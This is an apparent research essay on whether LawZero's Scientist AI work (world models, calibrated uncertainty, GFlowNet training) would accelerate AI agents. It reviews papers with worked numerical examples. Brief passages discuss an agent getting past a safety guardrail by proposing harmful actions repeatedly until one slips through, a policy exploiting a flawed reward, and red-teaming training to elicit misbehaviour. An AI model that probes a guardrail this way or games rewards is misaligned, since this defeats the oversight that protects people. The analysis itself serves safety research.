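Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to predict what it would see after each action in the game ALFWorld. In the normal version, the reward depended on how closely the prediction matched the actual observation. In a second version, the prediction was compared with an observation from an unrelated moment in the game, so the model was trained on wrong answers. In a third version, a coin flip decided the reward.

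| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one try | Tasks solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on true outcomes more than tripled the success rate. Training on wrong outcomes gave about nine-tenths of that gain, even though it made the predictions much worse, and training on coin flips gave almost three-quarters of it. The success rate was less than 3 percentage points higher with true outcomes than with wrong ones.

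Most of the benefit seems to have come from the practice itself. Before training, 63% of the model's steps failed to produce an action the game would carry out, and it repeated itself in a quarter of its steps. All three versions of the training sharply reduced both problems. In one recorded example, an agent that had learned from wrong outcomes reasoned that the microwave would not heat its apple, tried the microwave anyway, and went on to finish the task.

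When the game did not list the permitted actions, the agent that had learned from true outcomes solved 9% of tasks in one try, although it was the best predictor of the three. The other two solved over 14%.

This experiment weakens the case for premise 2 because it shows that comparing an agent before and after training can make the world model seem far more helpful than it is. Theezperiment isn't conclusive, because the model was small and started out so badly that almost any practice might have helped. In ScienceWorld, a second text game about school science, Che and colleagues found an even wider gap in prediction accuracy, which was 72% after training on true outcomes and 10% after training on wrong ones. But both agents solved fewer than 2% of tasks in one try, so this result is weak evidence about how much prediction helps a competent agent.

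### Do capable agents already contain a world model?

Two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind provide some of the strongest theoretical support for world models. Both prove that an agent of a certain kind must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to. They don't prove that agents would improve if someone gave them a better model.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives goals with up to n steps. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its allowed failure rate. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can get from any state to any other.

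The proof recovers the model by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose that restarting a crashed service works 70% of the time, and we want to learn this number only by watching the agent. We tell it to do one of two things:

- Press key A, and then have at most k successes in ten restarts.
- Press key B, and then have more than k successes in ten restarts.

A competent agent presses the key for the more likely result. At k = 6, the probability of more than six successes is about 65%, so a perfect agent presses B. At k = 7, the probability of more than seven is about 38%, so it presses A. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 70%. If we repeat this for every state and action, we recover the whole world model from the agent's choices alone.

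For an agent that is less than perfect, the error in each probability p has an upper limit:

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 50% and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the estimate drawn from the agent's choices is off by at most 7.5 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and by at most 0.75 points if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have accurate knowledge of how its environment works. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only cares about the next step doesn't need this knowledge, and its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

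An experiment tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had low average error. That error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

In the earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know about causes to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To judge risks well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

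Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned at least an approximate causal model. In the proof, they mix different changes in varying proportions and find the point at which the agent's best decision flips. Enough of these points reveal the causal links and their strengths. The conditions are strict, because the agent has to cope with changes to every variable that matters to its goal. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as making a diagnosis, although Richens and Everitt expect they could lift this restriction.

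Their paper also contains the converse, which is closer to premise 2. An accurate causal model is enough to work out the best decision for any goal that depends on the same variables, and small errors in the model make the decisions only slightly worse. In principle, then, a good causal model contains everything a planner needs to know about the world.

The theorem doesn't account for how much computation it takes to find those decisions. As the Go example showed, finding them can be the hard part even when the model is very simple. An agent might act badly because it doesn't know enough about the world or because it cannot use what it knows, and a better world model solves only the first problem.

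The theorems imply that a capable agent already has a good world model inside it. Adding a separate one might therefore speed it up very little, though it could help an agent that hasn't yet learned a good model much more. We would still need experiments to find out which kind of agent today's agents resemble.

Richens and colleagues think their result favours agents with explicit world models. They reason that if every general agent has to learn a model anyway, designers might as well work on learning one directly. That is a sensible research strategy, but it goes beyond what they proved. They note that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and that the agent need not plan with it.

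### The trade-off between predicting and acting

A separate predictor would be more valuable if training a model to act made it worse at predicting. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in language models. They compared models trained only to predict text with versions that were then trained on human preferences to make them useful assistants. The assistants were consistently worse at predicting the next word across nine collections of text, even chat transcripts, the kind of text assistants are supposed to produce. Further training on the same collections did not close the gap.

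Li and colleagues think the reason is that an agent has to make its own future behaviour predictable to carry out a long task, or it will wander off course. When they asked an assistant the same question a hundred times, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about sixty of the answers on average. A pure predictor can't narrow its output like this, because it has to allow for every way a text might continue.

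They argue that a model of fixed size must therefore lose some of one skill to gain the other, and suggest that an agent could consult a separate world model when it needs a forecast. This is the best argument that a non-agentic predictor would offer agent builders something they lack. If they are right, Bengio and colleagues would be working on forecasting, the skill that ordinary agent training weakens.

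But the evidence concerns models that are now several generations old, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also measured how well the models predict arbitrary text, rather than the consequences of actions. An assistant might become worse at predicting how a random web page continues and still predict accurately what happens when someone deletes a database.

In the newer experiment by Che and colleagues, training with coin flips improved both the agent's actions and its predictions, while training on wrong outcomes improved its actions and ruined its predictions. An agent's actions can therefore improve while its predictions get worse, but the experiment does not show a simple trade-off between the two. The model also had to write predictions throughout training, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a company trains a model only on completing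 tasks.

Agent builders may also be able to train one network to both predict and act. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that both can be forms of conditional prediction. The same network can learn to predict the next observation from the action, or the action from the goal. Meta's Code World Model (2025), one attempt to combine the two, is a language model trained partly on records of what happens as programs run, so that it could both write code and predict what the code does. If such combinations work well, builders will have less need for a separate predictor, though they could still borrow ideas about how to train one.

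### Can a predictor learn about causes without acting?

All of this assumes that a system like Scientist AI could learn a good causal model. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* claims there are strong theoretical reasons to think that a system cannot understand the world without taking actions, because observations alone reveal only correlations. If that is true, LawZero's world model will be poor and agent builders will find little in it to use.

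Observation alone can't always show which of two things causes the other. Suppose two lights are each on half of the time, and they match 80% of the time. The first light could be controlling the second, or the second could be controlling the first. Both theories predict the same observations, so watching the lights can't show which is right, but switching the first light by hand can. If the first controls the second, they will still match 80% of the time. Otherwise, they will match only 50% of the time. Richens and Everitt likewise say that finding causal structure is in general impossible without data from interventions or some extra assumptions.

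A commenter on the post replied that useful assumptions are easy to find. The commenter's examples were that causes usually come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they write that one thing caused another. The post's author answered that time order "is not going to help you solve much" and that a system that relies on what people have written about causes is an index of existing knowledge rather than a scientist.

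The argument about time order has merit, since a barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. The dismissal of written knowledge is less convincing, because the written record includes a huge number of experiments. When a medical journal reports what happened after doctors gave a drug to a random half of their patients, a reader can learn the effect of the intervention without intervening, and so can a system trained only on the journals.

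In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system can learn how to experiment just from records of experiments. They generated small worlds, each with five variables that affected one another in different ways. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used what it had found to push one variable as high as possible. The learner never acted during training and only learned to imitate recordings of the expert.

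In those recordings, D never influenced E. The researchers then put the learner into new worlds where D strongly influenced E and let it act for itself. It ran experiments, discovered the new link, and used it almost optimally. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

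Written explanations also let learners pick out the right cause, even from recordings in which two possible causes always appeared together. A 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word could use these strategies too, once its prompt contained a few examples of experiments with explanations.

These were toy worlds, and the learners could find the new links only if they could intervene at test time, not just watch. Scientist AI would have to rely on people to run its experiments, and could learn from the results only in a later round of training. That would be slow for a robot learning to walk, though much of science already works roughly this way.

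Lampinen and colleagues' results make the objection a weak answer to the acceleration worry. A non-agentic predictor may be limited to the causal knowledge in its data, but anyone who turns it into an agent also lets it experiment. This limit would then hold back LawZero's own system more than the agents other people build from it, and would also weaken the guardrail, which depends on the same causal knowledge.

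## Does calibrated uncertainty make planning with learned models work?

A planner that searches for the best predicted result tends to pick plans whose results its world model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) call such plans "false treasures" because they exist only in the model. They blame overconfidence and propose to reduce it by averaging over theories, as in the Scientist AI design. Their aim is to make the system's answers reliable, but this would also remove an obstacle for people who build planning agents. A planner gains a lot from knowing which predictions to distrust, so Premise 2 could hold even if LawZero's predictor were no more accurate than the models companies already have.

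### How a planner finds mistakes

Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans to choose from. Their true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical plan is worth about 0 and the best is worth a little over 3. The model estimates the values of 500 familiar plans exactly. Its estimates for the other 500, which are unfamiliar, include a random error with a standard deviation of 2.

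The estimates for the unfamiliar plans vary much more than their true values do. Their variance is 1² + 2² = 5, so their standard deviation is about 2.24. The highest of 500 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate for an unfamiliar plan is about 6.8. The best familiar plan has an estimate of only 3.0, so a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will almost always choose an unfamiliar one.

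That plan is worth far less than 6.8. Real differences between plans account for only a fifth of the variance in the estimates, so on average only a fifth of a high estimate is real:

expected true value = estimate ÷ (1 + error variance) = 6.8 ÷ 5 ≈ 1.4

A planner with calibrated uncertainty divides its estimates for the unfamiliar plans by five before comparing them with the rest, and then chooses the best familiar plan.

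| Planner | Apparent value of its choice | True value on average |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every estimate | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Discounts uncertain estimates | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Has exact estimates for all 1,000 plans | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The discount more than doubles the value of the chosen plan, even though it adds no information about any plan. Perfect knowledge of all 1,000 plans would add only another 0.2. The gain grows as the planner searches more plans. With 100,000 plans, half of them unfamiliar, the trusting planner picks a plan with an estimated value of about 9.4 and a true value of 1.9, while the cautious planner picks one with a true value of about 4.2. Companies that can afford a lot of search therefore have the most to gain from calibration.

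The discount doesn't help the planner choose among plans if the model is equally uncertain about all of them. If all 1,000 estimates have the larger error, the best-looking plan appears to be worth about 7.2 but is worth 1.4. Dividing every estimate by five leaves their order unchanged, so the planner picks the same plan. The lower estimate matters only if the planner has another option, such as handing the job to a person. If that option is reliably worth 2, a calibrated planner will take it, while an overconfident one will choose the plan it values at 7.2.

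### Why a better model isn't enough

Improving the model makes its mistakes smaller, but small mistakes add up over a long plan. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) derives a limit on how far a plan's real result can fall short of its predicted result. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point and the planner looks about 100 steps ahead, so a plan can earn at most 100 points. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the limit is 198 points, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the plan could earn. Janner and colleagues found this kind of analysis much too pessimistic in practice.

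*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some plan above another when the reverse is true in reality. The paper proves that if a planner may use any strategy, including ones that change over time, every model whose ranking differs from the real one is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all plans are equally good. Restricting the planner to a short list of strategies doesn't always prevent this, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid a milder form of the problem.

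These results are about whether there is any pair of plans that the model ranks in the wrong order. The planner may never encounter such a pair, or may lose little if it does. The results also apply to calibrated models, which still rank some plans wrongly, so calibration can make model exploitation rarer and less harmful but can't eliminate it.

### What uncertainty added in experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planning method tested on simulated robots. PETS trains five networks on different random samples of the robot's experience. Their predictions tend to differ more where the robot has less experience, so the differences measure the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. Each network also predicts a range of outcomes to account for randomness in the world. The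 planner simulates each candidate series of actions twenty times, using different networks, and averages the results. It takes the first action of the series with the best average, then plans again.

On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a strong method that learns without a world model. PETS performed much worse when Chua and colleagues replaced its five networks with a single network that predicted only one outcome. But a single network that modelled randomness did better than a group of networks that captured only ignorance. Bengio and colleagues propose averaging over rival theories, which mainly accounts for ignorance, so the experiment supports only part of their argument.

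MBPO, a method from Janner and colleagues, combines a similar group of networks with a simpler precaution. It uses the model to simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from situations the robot has really been in. On a four-legged robot, it learned as much from 300,000 steps of experience as SAC did from 3 million. Simulating a single step at a time was already hard to beat. On a hopping robot, the trained behaviour earned about as much reward in reality as in the model, so the robot wasn't exploiting the model's errors. An agent builder can therefore avoid much of the problem without very good uncertainty estimates by checking the model against reality often.

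This precaution is less useful when the agent can't collect new experience. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained robots entirely from old recordings and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the reward for each simulated step. They proved that if the uncertainty estimate is never too low, the penalized score is never higher than the real one, so the robot can't find false treasures. In the experiments, they used a rough estimate without that guarantee. Average scores on four tasks, with and without the penalty, were:

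| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Running, from recordings of running | 6,406 | 6,409 |
| Walking, from recordings of walking | 1,916 | 1,421 |
| Jumping, from recordings of running | 4,017 | −981 |
| Running at an angle, from recordings of running straight | 2,531 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference to ordinary running, but it made a very large difference on two tasks that the recordings didn't show, jumping and running at an angle. On both, the robot with the penalty did better than the best run in its recordings. The jumping result is less certain than it looks, because the runs without the penalty varied by thousands of points, and MBPO, which has no penalty, averaged 2,971. But MBPO also failed at running at an angle, scoring 14.

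The penalty doesn't always help. On one set of recordings of the hopping robot, MOPO scored 24, while MBPO scored 56 and a program that copied the recordings scored 112. A planner that avoids everything uncertain may reject good plans along with bad ones.

Newer work continues in both directions. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies an uncertainty penalty to real robots, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) uses the model only where its uncertainty is below a threshold. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) is closer to Scientist AI. It replaces the penalty with a Bayesian approach and includes a proof that this can have an advantage.

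The experiments support premise 2 for robots that learn from limited or old data. They also show that agent researchers were using uncertainty estimates without LawZero's help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial, already described these estimates as an important part of modern methods because they reduce model exploitation. To improve on what agent builders have, LawZero would need a better way to estimate uncertainty, especially for broad, messy problems that simulated robots don't face.

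### Choosing, exploring and holding back

Calibrated uncertainty can help an agent make better choices, as in the example of the 1,000 plans. It can also help the agent decide what to explore, and it can make the agent more cautious.

Exploration requires knowing whether uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. Suppose the online shop's server crashes ten times a year, and restarting it fixes the problem 70% of the time. A new remedy either always works or never does, with equal probability. For a single crash, restarting is better, because it has a 70% chance of working and the new remedy has a 50% chance. Over ten crashes, restarting works seven times on average. If the program tries the new remedy on the first crash and goes back to restarting if it fails, it fixes 8.15 crashes on average.

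If the new remedy instead works at random half of the time, it still has a 50% chance of success, but trying it teaches the program nothing useful. Trying it once and then restarting nine times gives 6.8 successes on average, which is worse than never trying it. Chua and colleagues likewise point out that exploring agents could waste time on pure noise if they can't distinguish it from their own ignorance.

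In *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and Sun, 2023), the agent uses one uncertainty estimate in two ways. It penalises actions with uncertain outcomes when it practises inside its model, because the model's errors could mislead it, and favours them when it acts in the real environment, because it will learn from the results. Adding COPlanner to strong existing methods made them learn faster and reach better final results.

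Better choices and better exploration are capabilities, because they help an agent achieve any goal, good or bad. Exploration can also make an agent more dangerous, since the agent tries actions whose effects it doesn't know. That is fine in a simulator but could be disastrous on a hospital's computers. A calibrated predictor doesn't by itself make an agent cautious, because a developer can turn a penalty for uncertainty into a bonus by changing a minus sign to a plus.

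Caution can improve an agent's performance as well as its safety. If the agent's best plan is worth 1.4 and a person's work is worth 2, handing over the job gets a better result with less risk, so companies have good reason to want this kind of caution. They have less reason to keep caution that serves only safety, where the agent gives up some chance of success to avoid harm, as the shop program did when it moved the logs instead of deleting them.

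### Language models that know when they are unsure

Agents based on language models rarely search thousands of simulated plans, but they also suffer from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for correct answers, so a confident guess costs nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues also asked the model to state how confident it was, and changed the reward to

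reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it earns 0.20 on average, and if it reports 60%, it earns 0.36. No other figure would earn more, so honesty about its confidence is the best policy.

Damani and colleagues found that this training made models much better calibrated without making them less accurate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. When a model answered a question several times, giving more weight to answers with higher stated confidence improved accuracy. This is the same kind of capability gain as in the example of the 1,000 plans, and it needed neither a separate world model nor a non-agentic predictor.

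Companies can also reward models for declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that models guess because most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. It suggests telling the model how many points it will lose for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

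OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of factual knowledge. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. The models differ in other ways, so calibration training may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison shows why a large safety gain might look like a small loss of capability on a benchmark that ranks models by accuracy.

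For agents, the most valuable use of calibration may be deciding when to ask for help. Suppose an agent always gets 45 steps of a 50-step task right and has a 70% chance of getting each of the other five right. It would finish without an error only 17% of the time. If it could identify the five doubtful steps, it could finish by asking a competent person about those, instead of having that person check all 50. Calibration would let a company give the agent much longer jobs while making sure that people see the risky decisions.

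This is probably the most realistic way for calibration research to strengthen commercial agents. But the example optimistically assumes that the agent recognizes every doubtful step. OpenAI and Damani et al. evaluated answers to questions with known solutions. A long task gives much less feedback about which steps were doubtful.

### Calibration under search

A model can be well calibrated on average and still mislead a planner. In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose that ten of the 500 plans the model classifies as familiar are in fact unfamiliar, so their estimates have the larger error but the model doesn't flag it. The model's stated uncertainty is still correct for 99% of the plans, so an ordinary calibration test would barely detect the problem. But the planner now picks one of those ten plans about 60% of the time, and the average value of its choice falls from 3.0 to less than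 2, which eliminates most of the benefit of calibration.

These errors are most likely in new situations. Chua and colleagues note that a network's predicted range of outcomes can be arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data. Even with the uncertainty penalty, MOPO's robot could run at angles of 30 and 45 degrees but not 60 or 90. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar situations, such systems may behave unpredictably.

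Bengio and colleagues hope to do better by representing uncertainty differently. They noted in 2025 that most earlier Bayesian work on neural networks estimated which internal settings of the network fit the data. Scientist AI's network instead generates causal theories, which could work better in new situations. Theories that fit the same data may predict different outcomes for an untried action, which would signal to the planner that the outcome is uncertain.

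But the network has to generate the right theories. If every theory it generates leaves out the same hazard, they will all predict that the action is safe. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that even an honest Predictor can be wrong because of missing data, poor starting assumptions or a set of theories that doesn't include the true one. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built a Bayesian predictor of this kind at the scale of the leading language models.

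Agent builders also have other ways to reduce model exploitation. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) constrained the planner so that it didn't fit its plans too closely to a faulty model. A company that trains an agent to write software can often run the agent's code to see whether it works. Better uncertainty estimates would matter more in robotics or medicine, where mistakes are serious and real trials are slow.

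LawZero's guardrail faces the same problem, even if LawZero leaves planning to others. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes the guardrail is searching for errors in the Predictor's harm estimates. If the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of harmful actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 300 harmful actions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A guardrail for capable agents therefore needs uncertainty estimates that stay reliable when an agent searches for their errors. If LawZero learns how to produce them, it will also have solved one of the main problems of planning with a learned model.

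## Has amortized inference already been used to train agents?

Yes, university and company researchers have been training language models since 2023 with methods taken from GFlowNets, the networks that Bengio and colleagues suggested for sampling causal theories in Scientist AI. The models became better at mathematics, at programming and at getting other models to break their rules. None of the papers discussed below reports that a company has trained a released model this way.

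GFlowNets are the most direct test of the acceleration worry because Bengio himself introduced them, with four colleagues, in 2021. Early uses included the search for new biological sequences. A laboratory that can test only twenty candidates wants twenty good ones that differ from each other. The Scientist AI design needs the same variety among theories.

### How a GFlowNet works

A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of choices, such as adding one atom to a molecule or one word to a sentence. Suppose a small network writes two-word explanations for the online shop's failure. It can write "disk full" or "disk broken", which each have a reward of 1, or "power cut", which has a reward of 2. It should produce each explanation in proportion to its reward, which means 25% of the time for each "disk" explanation and 50% for "power cut". So it must begin with "disk" half of the time and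 then choose evenly between "full" and "broken".

With three explanations, anyone can work out these probabilities by hand. With billions, nobody can list the rewards or add them up. Trajectory balance, a condition that Malkin and colleagues published in 2022, lets the network learn from one attempt at a time:

Z × P_F(path) = R(x) × P_B(path | x)

- x is the finished object, and R(x) is its reward.
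- The path is the series of choices that built x.
- P_F(path), the forward probability, is what we get by multiplying the probabilities that the network gave to each choice.
- P_B(path | x), the backward probability, is the share of x's probability that belongs to this path when several paths lead to x.
- Z is a number that the network learns during training. At the end, it should equal the sum of all rewards.

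The backward probability, P_B, matters for objects that can be built in more than one order, such as causal graphs. The network can draw the arrows of a two-arrow graph in either order, so without a correction it would count the same graph twice. Text written from left to right can be built in only one order, so its P_B is 1.

If the condition holds for every path, the network samples objects in proportion to their reward, as *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) explains. In the example, the left side for "disk full" is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which matches its reward. If the network instead started with "disk" 80% of the time, the left side would rise to 1.6 for "disk full" and fall to 0.8 for "power cut", whose reward is 2. Training penalizes the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, so it would make "disk full" less likely and "power cut" more likely.

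A developer can greatly change the network's behaviour by raising the rewards to a power. If we raise them to the tenth power, they become 1, 1 and 1,024, and the network writes "power cut" 99.8% of the time. The sampler is now almost a maximizer, as the shop program was when it looked for an action that would have worked ten times in a row. But "disk full" and "disk broken" are still equally likely, because equal rewards stay equal when raised to the same power. This matters for language models, since a problem often has several correct solutions with the same reward.

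### The link to reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward. A common variant, entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the choices are. If the reward in this variant is the logarithm of the GFlowNet's reward, the best behaviour is to sample in proportion to the original rewards. For the three explanations, the sums are:

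| Behaviour | Average log reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "power cut" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Each explanation a third of the time | 0.23 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 25%, 25% and 50% | 0.35 | 1.04 | 1.39 |

No other mixture scores higher than 1.39, which is the logarithm of 4, the sum of the rewards.

When several paths lead to the same object, the equivalence needs an adjustment. A plain entropy bonus rewards variety among paths, so the network would produce a graph with three arrows too often, because it can draw the arrows in six orders. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tiapkin, Deleu and others have shown that GFlowNets solve an entropy-regularized problem once the decision process is modified. Text needs no modification because only one path leads to each text.

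Results can therefore move between GFlowNet research and reinforcement learning in both directions. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, note that for text their GFlowNet objective is equivalent to path consistency, a reinforcement-learning objective from 2017. Agent researchers had a form of this objective four years before anyone proposed GFlowNets. Soft Actor-Critic, the method that PETS outperformed on the running robot, also uses an entropy bonus. In the other direction, a method that makes GFlowNets easier to train would probably be useful for reinforcement learning.

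Premise 1 is hardly in doubt for this component. A developer can train an agent just by changing the reward, as with the generator of experiments.

### Reasoning as inference

Hu and colleagues, including Bengio, applied GFlowNets to language models. They treated a model's written reasoning as a hidden cause of the answer. Given a question and its correct answer, they asked which lines of reasoning could plausibly have led from one to the other.

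A language model can easily score a line of reasoning by computing the joint probability of the question, the reasoning and the answer. Finding good reasoning is much harder, because the model generates text from left to right and cannot use the answer before reaching it. Hu and colleagues used the score as the reward and trained the model to produce each line of reasoning with probability proportional to its score. After training, the model could reason about new questions without searching again, which makes this a form of amortized inference.

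In a simple demonstration, a model prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100 strongly favoured some numbers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained it to give valid numbers, but it still favoured some of them because every valid number earned the same reward. Training with a GFlowNet objective made the distribution almost perfectly even.

Their arithmetic test is closer to what agents do. A model with 6 billion parameters had to add and subtract several numbers, using a calculator that accepted only two at a time. It therefore had to plan a series of calculator calls. The training data had 50 worked examples and 1,000 more questions with only the final answers. Accuracy on new problems was:

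| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Supervised training on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| GFlowNet objective | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The training data contained no problems with five numbers, so the last column shows how well each method worked on problems longer than those used in training.

These are large gains, but the test put PPO at a disadvantage because the reward came from the original model's own probabilities, which did not reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad. PPO found outputs that scored well but weren't valid calls to the calculator, much as an overconfident planner pursues rewards that don't exist. Developers of reasoning models now mostly use rewards that are harder to exploit because a program can check them, such as whether the final answer is right.

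The advantage can also disappear with more data. On another task, classifying statements in film reviews as fact or opinion, the GFlowNet-trained model scored 71% after ten labelled examples, against 64% for supervised training. After fifty, supervised training was slightly ahead, at 90% against 88%. Hu and colleagues note that their method improves a model's inference but does not add to its knowledge.

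### Faster training

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) used the same mathematics to speed up reinforcement learning. The team again included Bengio, and its members came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, Mila, the Université de Montréal and KAIST, a university in South Korea. The paper appeared in March, a month after the Scientist AI design.

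Most reinforcement learning for language models repeats a cycle in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the model learns from the scores. The learning step has to wait for the writing, which is slow. Standard methods also assume that the current version of the model wrote the answers, so answers from earlier versions quickly become less useful for training.

Trajectory balance doesn't have this restriction, because the condition must hold for every possible answer, whoever wrote it. For a language model, the penalty on an answer y is

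(log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − β r(y))²

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gave it, r(y) is its score, and β sets how strongly the score counts. Bartoldson and colleagues had several processors continuously add generated answers to a shared pool while another trained the model on them.

They tested the new system on three tasks with small models. In grade-school mathematics, it trained a 1-billion-parameter model nearly fifty times faster than VinePPO, the only rival method that reached a similar accuracy. But it was only 1.5 times faster and 1.8% more accurate than the rival optimized for speed, which also generated text and learned at the same time. In summarizing forum posts, it was about five times faster than similar rivals.

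The third task was red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make another model misbehave. The new system was about seven times faster than the baseline, an earlier GFlowNet method that worked in turns, but it used more processors. In the larger test, eight processors took 5.7 hours where one had taken 37.4, so total processor time rose from about 37 hours to 46. The time saved still matters a great deal to a company in a race.

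The system could reuse old answers, but it also needed a good supply of new ones, which were better for training. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 67% of the time when 40% of the training questions used the most recent answers, and 82% of the time when 50% did.

### Better scores on mathematics and code

FlowRL applied the method outside Bengio's group. Zhu and colleagues, from eight institutions, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Microsoft Research and Stanford, wanted to stop reasoning models from settling on one kind of solution and ignoring other valid ones.

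FlowRL's main baselines were PPO and GRPO, a popular method that has the model write a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL's average was only three to four points higher than the other two, and on one of the six benchmarks it scored ten points below GRPO. FlowRL also did better than both baselines on three programming benchmarks. When another language model rated how varied the solutions were, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO.

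Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found in *GFlowRL* that the small extra network FlowRL trained to estimate Z for each question did nothing useful. When they replaced its output with random noise, average accuracy on mathematics went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network was trained from scratch for only a few hundred steps, so its estimates were already mostly noise. It also made training unstable, and 55 of 421 steps produced enormous, erratic updates. All six authors worked at Microsoft Research, and two had also worked on FlowRL.

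They removed this network and estimated Z from the group of answers that GRPO-style training already collects. Bartoldson and colleagues had used a similar estimate the year before. The result was much more stable, and Liu and colleagues could train far larger models. Average scores on the mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
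| 30 billion parameters | 74.5% | 75.8% | Training failed | 78.3% |
| 235 billion parameters | 81.3% | 82.4% | Training failed | 83.4% |

GFlowRL's lead over GRPO shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.5 and then to about 1, partly because strong models have less room to improve. But the share of GRPO's errors that GFlowRL removed also fell, from about 12% to 10% to 5%. A one-point lead in a single training run could be luck. However, the largest model was trained for only 30 steps with GFlowRL, compared with 100 with GRPO, and was still improving when training stopped.

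The bottom row matters most for the acceleration worry, because frontier companies train large, strong models. That row gives premise 2 only weak support. The small models' results were more impressive. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces, compared with 1891 for OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model of 2024. DeepCoder, a model of the same size whose developers had carefully improved GRPO, reached 1936. GFlowRL's 112-point lead over that stronger baseline was much smaller than its lead of more than 300 points over plain GRPO at the 7-billion size.

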